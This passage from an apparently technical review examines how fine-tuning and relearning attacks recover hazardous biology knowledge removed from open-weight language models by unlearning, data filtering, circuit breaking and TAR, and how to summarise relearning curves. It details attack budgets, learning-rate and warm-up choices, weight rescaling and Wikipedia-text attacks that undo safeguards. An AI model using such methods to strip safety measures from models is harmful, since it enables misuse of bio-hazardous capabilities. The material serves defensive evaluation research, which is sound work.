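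Both effects usually make the curve understate what a short attack can do, and Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early checkpoints do not show the least training an attacker would need. However, a gradual start can sometimes make an attack stronger. TAR resisted attacks that started at the full learning rate but failed against a longer warm-up.

To measure how recovery depends on attack length, an evaluator can run a separate attack for each length, with its own schedule. Because most of the lengths are short, running all 21 would take only about three times as many steps as the single long run, or 10,516 steps at one learning rate. Tuning the rate for each length would multiply that figure.

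### More steps or more examples

The full attack trains on 27,000 examples, of which only 9,000 are distinct. After $s$ steps, the attacker has used $8s$ examples, counting repeats, and $\min(8s,\,9000)$ distinct ones. Up to step 1,125, every step uses new examples, so the curve does not separate the effect of more training on harmfulness from the effect of more data. After that, the attacker repeats the same examples in the same order.

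The difference matters in practice, because repetition costs only compute, while new examples of specialised hazardous material may be hard to find.

The original tests of sharpness-aware unlearning separate the two on a small scale. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, used NPO to remove biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). They then trained on a few examples from the forget set. These are the resulting accuracies on WMDP-Bio, averaged over five random draws of examples:

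| Attack | Presentations | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, once | 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, twice | 40 | 60% | 37% |
| 40 examples, once | 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 20 examples, three times | 60 | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, once | 60 | 63% | 55% |

Against the model with SAM, 60 different examples recovered 14 points more than 20 examples shown three times. Against the plain NPO model, the two attacks recovered almost the same amount, probably because both brought its accuracy nearly back to that of the original Zephyr, about 65%.

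For the long attack on harmful answers, a similar test could compare 27,000 distinct examples shown once with 9,000 shown three times and 1,000 shown 27 times, all with the same schedule.

### How far the result applies to removed knowledge

An attack on refusals, as in TamperBench, only has to change how the model behaves, but an attack on an unlearned model has to recover facts that may be gone. The effect of a longer attack on an unlearned model therefore depends on the attacker's data. If the data contains none of the tested facts, as in the experiments by Deeb and Roger, recovery should level off once the attack has uncovered what it can, and the doubling check works well. If the attacker trains on the forget set, accuracy can keep rising even in a model with nothing to recover. The never-trained reference in *Distance Is Not Enough* was still improving after ten epochs. In this case,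 failing the doubling check does not show that knowledge survived, so the evaluator has to run the longer attack on the reference too.

Sharpness-aware unlearning is the one defence in the study that began as a way to remove knowledge. It searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the forget loss low even after the most harmful small change $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_r(\theta).$$

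Here $L_f$ is a loss that is low when the model has forgotten, $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For small $\rho$, the worst change points along the gradient of $L_f$, and the first term becomes approximately

$$L_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

The method therefore penalizes steep slopes, which would let an attacker undo the forgetting quickly.

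Fan and colleagues set SAM's radius to $\rho=0.01$, which is small compared with how far an attacker can move the weights. One Adam step of $10^{-5}$ on each of seven billion weights moves the model about $\sqrt{7\times10^9}\times10^{-5}\approx0.84$, or 84 times $\rho$. The step does not follow the worst direction exactly, and the table shows that SAM helps well beyond this radius. But the objective itself offers no protection that far out, which fits Zloczower and colleagues' argument that continued training moves a model out of the region its defence was designed for.

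Their test of the method is weak evidence about knowledge, though. They replaced the biology papers with harmful answers and retained safe answers and harmless instructions. On Zephyr, the resulting model was already more harmful at release than the other defended models. They also applied the defence through LoRA at $r=8$ to the same matrices that the attacker then trained at $r=16$, so the attacker could in principle cancel the defence exactly.

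The original experiment is more informative. Doubling the attacker's data from 20 examples to 40 raised the SAM model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 30% to 50%, and accuracy was still rising at 60 examples. The experiment therefore shows that SAM slows recovery, but not at what accuracy recovery would stop. A longer test would also have to track the model's usefulness, because *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that models unlearned with NPO and SAM can collapse under relearning attacks, and a collapsed model would score low even if it still held the knowledge.

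## Deep Ignorance: a large budget against models that never learned the material

To distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning, researchers need a reference model that never learned the material. For real subjects, someone has to pretrain a model on data without that material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove hazardous biology, then fine-tuned them on papers about that subject for up to 10,000 steps.

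### Filtered, unfiltered and unlearned models

All the models have the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. Both filters use a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the hazardous papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. The strong filter drops every document that contains at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The weak filter does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage of 50 billion tokens it passes the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restores nearly half of them. Neither filter did much harm to general performance. Accuracy on MMLU was 44.9% without filtering, 44.8% with the weak filter and 43.2% with the strong one.

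O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as RR, to the unfiltered model. A second version adds latent adversarial training, the "LAT" in RMU+LAT. The experiment has an original model, unlearned models and reference models never trained on the material, all from the same pretraining recipe.

The filtered models were never trained on the removed papers, so their curves under attack show how quickly such a model learns the subject for the first time. A circuit-breaking model that had lost the knowledge should relearn it at about the same pace. If it relearns much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

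The filtered models are an imperfect baseline because the filters removed much more than hazardous biology. When O'Brien and colleagues dropped only documents that the classifier rated more likely hazardous than not, they removed 0.94% of the main-stage documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. The filtered models may therefore lack much of the ordinary biology that would help them understand the attacker's papers. An unlearned model that kept this background could learn faster even if it had no hidden hazardous knowledge, so a small lead over the filtered models would be weak evidence that it had any.

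The curves also apply only to these models, which trained on far less text than other open models of similar size and scored lower on WMDP-Bio. A Llama model might not learn at the same rate. But O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models, so other researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and compare the result with the filtered ones.

### What the test format adds

A model can do well on the full WMDP-Bio test without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, more than either filtered model. The strong-filter model scores 39.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, but this doesn't necessarily mean it learned the material the filter was supposed to remove.

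They made two stricter tests. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues removed those, leaving 868. The second is a cloze test, which never shows the model the four options together. For each candidate answer $a$ to a question $q$, the evaluator calculates

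$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid q),$$

where $|a|$ is the length of the answer, and counts the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. This test has 1,076 questions, because some, such as those with the option "all of the above", make no sense without the list.

| Model before any attack | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
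| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The strong-filter model has more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on each multiple-choice test, but none of it on the cloze test. Removing the guessable questions didn't change the multiple-choice share, perhaps because a model can often rule out one or two options even when it can't identify the right one.

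This can inflate the measured recovery in any experiment that uses the full test. Suppose unlearning has reduced the unfiltered model's accuracy to 25%, and an attack then teaches it only to pick the longest answer. Its accuracy rises to 46%, and an evaluator who subtracts chance would conclude that the attack had recovered $(46-25)/(52.8-25)$, or about three quarters, of the knowledge.

Two of O'Brien and colleagues' other experiments suggest that something like this happens in practice. One was a latent-space attack, which used 32 practice questions to optimize a disturbance to the model's internal activations without changing its weights. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. A model can't learn much biology from 32 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models picked up general tricks for multiple-choice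 questions.

In the other experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology papers to the final stage of pretraining, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. Since the papers should not have taught correct answers, the researchers again suspect that the models had become better at exploiting the tests.

Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores. Training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, filtered to remove hazardous biology, raised accuracy on the 868 questions by about two points for both the weak-filter model and the unfiltered one.

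The cloze test, however, can miss knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 72.4% on the full test and 46.3% on the cloze version, and it probably knows more than its cloze score reflects. The unfiltered model also scores only 11 points above chance before the attack, so a sampling error of 1.3 points is large relative to the range being measured. Reporting both formats, as Deep Ignorance does, is better than choosing one.

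### Ten thousand steps on hazardous papers

The attacker trains for two epochs on the WMDP-Bio forget set, which contains 24,453 papers. Splitting the papers into passages of up to 2,048 tokens gives about 80,000 distinct examples. At a batch size of 16, two epochs come to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The learning rate is $2\times10^{-5}$. O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and plotted the mean accuracy with a band of one standard deviation.

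The attack favors the attacker in one respect, because the benchmark's questions were written from papers in this collection. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a plausible alternative, training on the 80,000 filtered-out documents that the classifier rated most hazardous. With the same number of tokens, the WMDP papers raised accuracy more in both formats, especially on the cloze test.

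Every model improved under the main attack. The circuit-breaking models returned to the unfiltered model's level early in the run, while the filtered models stayed noticeably below it to the end, in both formats. O'Brien and colleagues plot these results without listing the final accuracies, so readers can't calculate an exact recovery rate. On the cloze test, the curves for the filtered and unfiltered models all lie between roughly 25% and 45%.

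The early part of the run is the most informative about unlearning. The circuit-breaking and filtered models were trained on the same papers during that time, but only the circuit-breaking models returned to the original level. New knowledge from the papers and practice with the test format therefore can't explain most of their gain. Better initial knowledge of general biology might explain some of it, but probably not such an early return, since the filtered models don't reach the original level in 10,000 steps.

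The filtered models' scores rose because further training taught them some of the material. The curves therefore don't support Casper's statement, in a University of Oxford press release, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI, the research group where O'Brien worked on the project, is more careful in its summary for general readers, *Deep Ignorance*. The group claims that filtering makes a model resistant to tampering, but does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

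### Wikipedia text and the missing control

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' accuracy on WMDP-Bio did not change over about 12,000 steps, but the circuit-breaking models quickly lost their protection.

When Qi and colleagues attacked TAR with text that lacked the answers, they had no model untrained on the material to use as a check that the text taught nothing relevant. The filtered models provide that check here. If WikiText contained enough biology to raise the circuit-breaking models' scores, it should have raised the filtered models' scores too. It did not, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the circuit-breaking models.

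The result also shows that an attacker with no hazardous data could undo circuit breaking by training on Wikipedia text for long enough. This attack had seemed fairly weak in the study by Che and colleagues, who trained for 50 steps at most.

### How the budget compares with earlier ones

O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest attack settings from ten earlier studies of hazardous biology. The table gives seven of them, and its last column multiplies steps by batch size. The maxima in a row may come from different runs, so this product is an upper limit on the number of training examples shown to the model in any one run, counting repeats.

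| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| TAR's developers | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
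| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The ranking of the attacks by size depends on the unit. The attack by Łucki and colleagues has three times as many steps as the one by Qi and colleagues but presents less than a twentieth as many examples. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues has the highest value in every column except batch size, with ten times as many steps as the one by Qi and colleagues but only two and a half times as many example presentations.

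Some entries are too low. Fan and colleagues used up to 60 distinct examples, and Che and colleagues list attacks with 400 examples and up to 50 steps. The entry for Deeb and Roger may be too high, since 1,570 steps would be ten epochs and their attack ran for six. The most important omission is a pair of 5,000-step attacks in the original version of the TAR paper, whose revised version used 500 steps by default. An attack of 10,000 steps is only twice as long as those two, and at a batch size of 32 or more, 5,000 steps would match or exceed 160,000 presentations.

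The main difference remains that much shorter attacks defeated TAR and most other unlearning methods, while the filtered models were still behind after 10,000 steps.

### Large for an experiment, small for an attacker

The attacker's 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. A run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, while pretraining one model took roughly 15,600 chip-hours on slightly older H100s. A sweep of 40 full-length attacks would take less than a tenth of the chip-hours used to pretrain the model.

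O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect data to be the harder constraint. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than \$200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate may be too high for an attacker who is content with published research, since the papers in the forget set come from PubMed, a public index of medical literature. The estimate is more plausible for truly hazardous material, which is harder to find and takes expertise to recognise.

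An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues included the abstract of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this attack, but not when they also fine-tuned the model, and no combination of defences withstood both attacks together.

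Filtering also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at keeping out harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues took a smaller model that another team had pretrained without toxic and harmful text, and attacked it by fine-tuning on harmful answers for about 1,200 steps. It was only slightly more resistant than its unfiltered counterpart. They suggest that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests from very little training because complying takes no precise information.

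### One learning rate and an average of four runs

Deep Ignorance searched less thoroughly for a strong attack than TamperBench or the TAR retest did. O'Brien and colleagues say they did their best to tune their attacks, and they tried mixing in WikiText, which didn't help. But they report only one learning rate for the fine-tuning attack, which they used for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Sakamoto and colleagues found that LoRA did best at ten times the rate that suited full fine-tuning, so the learning rate in the two LoRA runs may have been too low.

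The learning rate affects fresh learning as well as recovery. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the never-trained reference also learned more at higher rates, up to a point. The filtered models' curves are therefore only a lower bound on how fast they could learn.

Warming up the learning rate may have helped too. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models trained on false biology, warm-up made training more stable and the attacks slightly more successful.

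Averaging the four runs hides the strongest one, as the average over attacks did for TAR, but here the published band puts a limit on how much the mean can conceal. For any $n$ numbers with mean $\bar{x}$ and sample standard deviation $s$,

$$x_{\max}\ \le\ \bar{x}+\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}\,s,$$

which for four runs is $\bar{x}+1.5\,s$. The best run can lie at most half a band-width beyond the band's upper edge, counting the width from the mean to the edge. This covers only the runs that took place, and a better learning rate could still go higher.

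One reason to trust this result more than the original claims for TAR is that filtering only changes the training data, while TAR trains a model against particular attacks. Filtering is therefore less likely to have a hidden weakness to some ordinary attack setting, as TAR has to a long warm-up.

### Later tests of filtered models

A paper from October 2026 attacked two of the released models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) changes the scale of some weights before the attack without changing anything the model does. Attention layers compare two tokens, $x$ and $y$, through a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$. Multiplying one matrix by a number $\alpha$ and dividing the other by it leaves the comparison as it was:

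$$(\alpha W_Q x)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha}W_K y\right)=(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y).$$

The rescaling does change fine-tuning, however. The gradient for the shrunken matrix is $\alpha$ times as large, and each change to that matrix has $\alpha$ times as much effect because the other matrix has grown. Under plain gradient descent, the rescaling therefore multiplies the effective learning rate of the shrunken matrix by $\alpha^2$ (64 when $\alpha=8$) and divides that of the other matrix by the same factor.

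The attack was 293 steps of full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, at a batch size of four. Rescaling with $\alpha=8$ raised the filtered model's final accuracy on held-out WMDP-Bio questions by 8.7 points. Rescaling the unfiltered model with $\alpha=1/24$ lowered its final accuracy by 17.3 points. Rescaling does not change a model's knowledge, so the outcome of a fixed attack depends partly on how the weights are scaled.

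The evidence for the filtered model is weaker than for the unfiltered one. The number of steps and the two differences are consistent with testing on 104 of the benchmark's 1,273 questions and training on the rest. If so, 8.7 points is nine questions, and each score has a sampling error of nearly five points. The experiment is also much shorter than the original attack and trains on different data, so it doesn't overturn the result at 10,000 steps, but it adds to the doubt about relying on one learning rate.

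A tuned attack on other filtered models gives a strikingly different impression of how long filtering holds. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models of up to 1.03 billion weights after removing the most medical 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model before fine-tuning. For each model they chose the learning rate and schedule that reached this point soonest, and they averaged three seeds. These are the results for the largest size:

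| Defence | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on the equivalent of about 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on more than a hundred times that share, and it stayed behind. Tuning may account for some of the difference, but the studies also define catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi measure loss on medical papers, which a model can lower by picking up vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts, and they compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one that has had no extra training. O'Brien and colleagues test specific facts, and their unfiltered model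 also improves during the attack. A claim that filtering resists a certain number of training tokens therefore needs to specify the test and the comparison model.

The last row of the table also complicates the use of fresh learning as a yardstick. For suppression, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on medical text every 50 steps of pretraining. The resulting model needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as the model that had never read the removed documents. The latter already had no knowledge of their contents, so the suppression must have made the subject harder to learn. If an unlearned model relearns more slowly than a never-trained one, the extra delay likewise comes from an obstacle to training, which a different attack may avoid.

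## Turning a relearning curve into one number

A relearning curve tracks recovered knowledge step by step, and the curves of two unlearned models can cross, so which model has recovered less can depend on the step. O'Brien and colleagues published whole curves for the filtered models, which is practical for a handful of models. To rank many models, researchers have to reduce each curve to one number, and the ranking can depend on how they do it.

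*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a separate project from TamperBench, proposed a number called the tamper resistance integral (TRI) and used it to rank 11 open-weight models.

### The tamper resistance integral

The TRI multiplies two scores at each step $t$ of an attack and averages the product over the whole attack:

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\times\text{Capability}(t)\;dt$$

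Safety is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and ARC (school science). A high TRI is good for the defender. The published formula leaves out the division by the attack length $T$, but every published score is below 1, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided by it.

They attacked each model with full fine-tuning for 500 steps, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of eight. They tested it before the attack and after every 100 steps, with 100 questions from each benchmark, and averaged the results over four attacks. Each attack used a different training set: biology papers, AI-written conversations about biology, the WMDP-Bio forget set, or harmless text followed by hazardous text.

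Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability before averaging, so a model gets credit only for being safe and capable at the same time. Suppose safety is 0.9 in the first half of an attack and 0.3 in the second, while capability goes from 0.3 to 0.9. Both average 0.6, so multiplying the averages would give 0.36. The TRI is 0.27, because the product is $0.9\times0.3$ in both halves.

| Model | TRI |
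|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting (RR) | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

These scores are hard to interpret as tamper resistance. A model that guesses on every question has a safety of about 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25, so its TRI is about 0.19, which is higher than TAR's and close to Llama 3.2 1B's. TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average capability was 0.144. The model probably often failed to give a recognisable answer, which the safety score counts as a success. The low TRI does at least reflect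 the damage that TAR did to the model.

Eight of the 11 models had no tamper defence, so their scores mostly reflect their initial accuracy. If a model has the same accuracy $a$ on WMDP-Bio and on the general tests, its score is $a(1-a)$, which is highest at 50% accuracy and falls as accuracy rises further. Most models do somewhat better on the general tests, which moves the peak, but the score still rises and then falls. This could explain why Qwen3 1.7B scored higher than both the smaller and the larger Qwen model. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that tamper resistance appears unrelated to size, but the formula could produce the same pattern in models with no resistance.

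Dahlgren and Muhamed also report that the LAT model outperformed the undefended baseline, but the difference is 0.005, and the LAT model is Llama 3 while the baseline is Llama 3.1. Halving the batch size lowered the TRI of Llama 3.1 by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292, which would have put it below the RR model. They take this as a sign that the TRI is stable. The change is small compared with the whole range of scores, but larger than the gaps between most neighbouring scores in the table. They also did not vary the learning rate, which has had much larger effects in other experiments.

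### When losing capability helps the defender

The way capability enters the TRI is also debatable. Midway through an attack, one model might have recovered 70% accuracy on WMDP-Bio and score 65% on the general tests, so its product is $0.30\times0.65\approx0.20$. Another might still be at chance on WMDP-Bio, but with its general accuracy cut to 25% by the attack, so its product is $0.75\times0.25\approx0.19$. The two models count almost equally in the TRI at that step, although only the first is useful to the attacker.

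A loss of capability before the attack counts against the defence, because the developer needs a useful model, but a loss during the attack counts against the attack, because the attacker needs one too. Trap defences such as CTRAP and SDD are designed to cause the second kind of loss, so the TRI would penalise them for working. One can avoid this by reporting usefulness at release separately and then, as TamperBench does, leaving out any attacked model that has lost too much of it.

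### Four ways to summarise a curve

The TRI belongs to a family of summaries based on the area under a curve. The main alternatives are the accuracy after a fixed number of steps and the number of steps needed to reach a threshold. An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. An attacker trains two unlearned models, and an evaluator measures their accuracy four times:

| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
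|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Relearning recovers some of Model A's unlearned knowledge almost at once and then no more. It takes longer to recover knowledge from Model B, but eventually recovers more than it did from Model A.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Looks less robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after 10 steps | 55% | 30% | A |
| Accuracy after 1,000 steps | 55% | 70% | B |
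| First test at 50% or above | step 10 | step 100 | A |
| First test at 60% or above | never | step 1,000 | B |
| Mean height, linear axis | 54.9 | 57.9 | B |
| Mean height, logarithmic axis | 50.0 | 42.5 | A |

Accuracy at a fixed budget is the easiest summary to understand and check. It estimates what an attacker with exactly that budget could achieve, as in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, but doesn't show how the model reached that accuracy. Its weakness is that the choice of budget can determine which method ranks best.

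A threshold summarizes the curve by how much training an attacker needs to reach a given level. The result is in natural units, such as tokens. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the RMU model reached an ordinary model's loss after 13 million tokens of biology text, and the strictly filtered model after 92 million. A model trained with a weaker filter, which removed biology articles but left in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed 85 million. The paper's own method, SGTM, lets biology text update only a small dedicated part of the network during pretraining and then sets that part to zero. The resulting model needed as many tokens as the strictly filtered one.

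Dividing an unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model never trained on the information gives a version of the anamnesis index, described in the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024). A value near 1 suggests that the information is gone, and a value well below 1 suggests that some is left. With the strictly filtered model as the reference, RMU scores $13/92\approx0.14$ and SGTM scores 1. According to the survey, a value far above 1 may also be a bad sign, because such a large change to the weights could itself reveal what the developer removed. Pretraining with suppression in the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi would score about 20.

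Thresholds have two practical problems. First, some models never reach the threshold during the attack, so their result is only known to be "more than 1,000 steps", which can't be averaged with the others. Second, where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in accuracy causes a large error in steps. Model B gains 20 points between steps 100 and 1,000, or about one point every 45 steps. An error of 1.3 points, which is typical for the full WMDP-Bio test, would change the step at which it reaches the threshold by about 60.

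*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports both an area and a threshold for the same attack, which uses up to 50 examples and 1,000 steps. The recovery area was 31.5 for the paper's method and 42.0 for a variant of NPO. The attack took 820 steps to recover 90% of the original performance against the paper's method and 290 against the NPO variant. The improvement is a 25% smaller area or a 2.8-fold delay, so a reader who saw only one figure could get quite a different impression of its size.

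### The area and its axis

Suppose that an evaluator measures scores $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ at steps $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_n$. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. Dividing by the width of the axis turns the area into a mean height, which has the same units as the score:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{lin}}=\frac{1}{t_n-t_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i)\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}$$

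For a logarithmic axis, every step number is replaced by its logarithm:

$$\bar{s}_{\log}=\frac{1}{\log t_n-\log t_0}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(\log t_{i+1}-\log t_i)\,\frac{s_i+s_{i+1}}{2}$$

For model A, the average heights of the three intervals are 40, 55 and 55. For model B they are 27.5, 40 and 60. On the linear axis, the intervals are 9, 90 and 900 steps wide:

$$A:\ \frac{9(40)+90(55)+900(55)}{999}\approx54.9,\qquad B:\ \frac{9(27.5)+90(40)+900(60)}{999}\approx57.9$$

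On the logarithmic axis, each interval covers a factor of ten and counts equally:

$$A:\ \frac{40+55+55}{3}=50.0,\qquad B:\ \frac{27.5+40+60}{3}=42.5$$

Each mean height is also the average success of a population of attackers who stop at different points. On the linear axis, every stopping point between 1 and 1,000 steps is equally likely. About 90% of these attackers train for more than 100 steps, so quick attacks have little effect on the result. On the logarithmic axis, an attacker is as likely to stop between 1 and 10 steps as between 100 and 1,000, and half of them stop before step 32. This axis suits an evaluator who doesn't know whether to expect a casual user with a few minutes of computing time or a well-equipped team. Neither axis represents an attacker who uses the whole budget, for whom only the best score within 1,000 steps matters. Model B is clearly worse against that attacker.

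The logarithmic result also depends on where the axis starts and ends. If both models stayed at their final accuracies up to step 100,000, the logarithmic means would be 52.0 for A and 53.5 for B, and B would look worse on both axes. A logarithmic axis can't include step 0, so an evaluator has to start at step 1 or later and report the accuracy before the attack separately.

The spacing of tests should suit the axis. In the example, 90% of the linear area lies between the last two tests, where the straight line is only a guess. If model B had reached 70% by step 200 and stayed there, its linear mean would be 65.9, eight points higher. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* measures recovery at steps that double from 1 to 64 and weights the intervals equally, which in effect makes the axis logarithmic. That spacing catches quick recovery. For models unlearned with SimNPO,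 32 steps closed more than half of the gap to the original model.

TamperTest has the opposite arrangement, with a linear axis and no test between steps 0 and 100. Many unlearning methods fail within 16 steps, and the TRI can't distinguish such a failure from one at step 90. If the product of safety and capability fell from 0.49 to 0.21 within the first ten steps, its true average over the first 100 would be about 0.22, but the trapezoid rule would give 0.35. This makes it harder to tell early failures from late ones, which was Dahlgren and Muhamed's reason for measuring during the attack.

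Even when tests are closely spaced, the early points on the curve from one long attack usually understate what a separate short attack could recover. A logarithmic mean gives those early points the most weight, so it benefits most from a separate run for each attack length.

### Subtracting what the attack teaches

An area includes knowledge that the attack itself supplies. The never-trained reference shows how much that is, and the original model shows how high the score could go. Let $s_U(t)$, $s_R(t)$ and $s_O(t)$ be the scores of the unlearned model, the reference and the original model after $t$ steps of the same attack. The normalised curve is

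$$N(t)=\frac{s_U(t)-s_R(t)}{s_O(t)-s_R(t)}.$$

The number is 0 when the unlearned model does no better than the reference and 1 when it does as well as the original. The recovery rate is a simpler measure that divides by the original's score but subtracts nothing.

The attack on TOFU's invented authors in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* supplies all three scores. Afterwards, the original scored 0.316 and the reference 0.070, so the gap between them was 0.246. The RMU model scored 0.195, so

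$$N=\frac{0.195-0.070}{0.246}\approx0.51.$$

The figure is 0.06 for gradient ascent and 0.02 for NPO. Relearning restored about half of the difference between a model trained on the authors and one never trained on them in the RMU model, and almost none of it in the other two.

The ratio becomes unstable when the gap in the denominator is small. This happens when the original model barely knew the material, or when the attack has taught it to the reference as well. If the three scores have independent errors of size $\sigma$ and the gap is $G$, the error in $N$ is approximately

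$$\frac{\sigma}{G}\sqrt{1+N^2+(1-N)^2}.$$

With $\sigma=1.3$ points and $N=0.5$, a gap of 40 points between the original and the reference gives an error of 0.04, but a gap of 5 points gives an error of 0.32. At 5 points, the normalised value could easily fall below 0 or rise above 1 by chance. Long attacks on forget-set text tend to close the gap, so the end of the curve may be the least reliable part. Averaging $N(t)$ over the curve would let a few such points dominate the average. A safer measure is the area between the unlearned model and the reference, divided by the area between the original and the reference.

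Plotting the reference without dividing by anything avoids the problem, but readers must then compare the curves by eye. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) does this for an attacker who trains on a tenth of the forgotten examples. The reference's extraction strength stays low throughout, and the paper's version of NPO stays close to it, while the extraction strength of models unlearned with ordinary RMU rebounds sharply.

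### Models with different starting points

Researchers without a reference often report the gain, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. Xiao and colleagues point out that gains are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. Their own main results for the computer-security questions in WMDP are a good example. They compare the combination of MLP Breaking and CIR with the same combination plus their method, MCU:

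| Comparison | Method | Before attack | After attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Main results | With MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched start | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched start | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

In the main results, the gain is two thirds (11.3 points) smaller with MCU, but only 5.6 of those points come from lower accuracy after the attack. The other 5.7 come from the MCU model having higher accuracy before the attack.

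To make a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning and attacked every copy. They allowed both methods the same maximum loss on Wikipedia text, then chose a pair of copies with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. In this pair, the MCU model gained 6.6 points less than the other model, almost entirely because its final accuracy was lower. Matching changed little on the biology questions, where the starting accuracies were already close. The final accuracies were 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the test groups are small, and even the security group has only about 41 questions.

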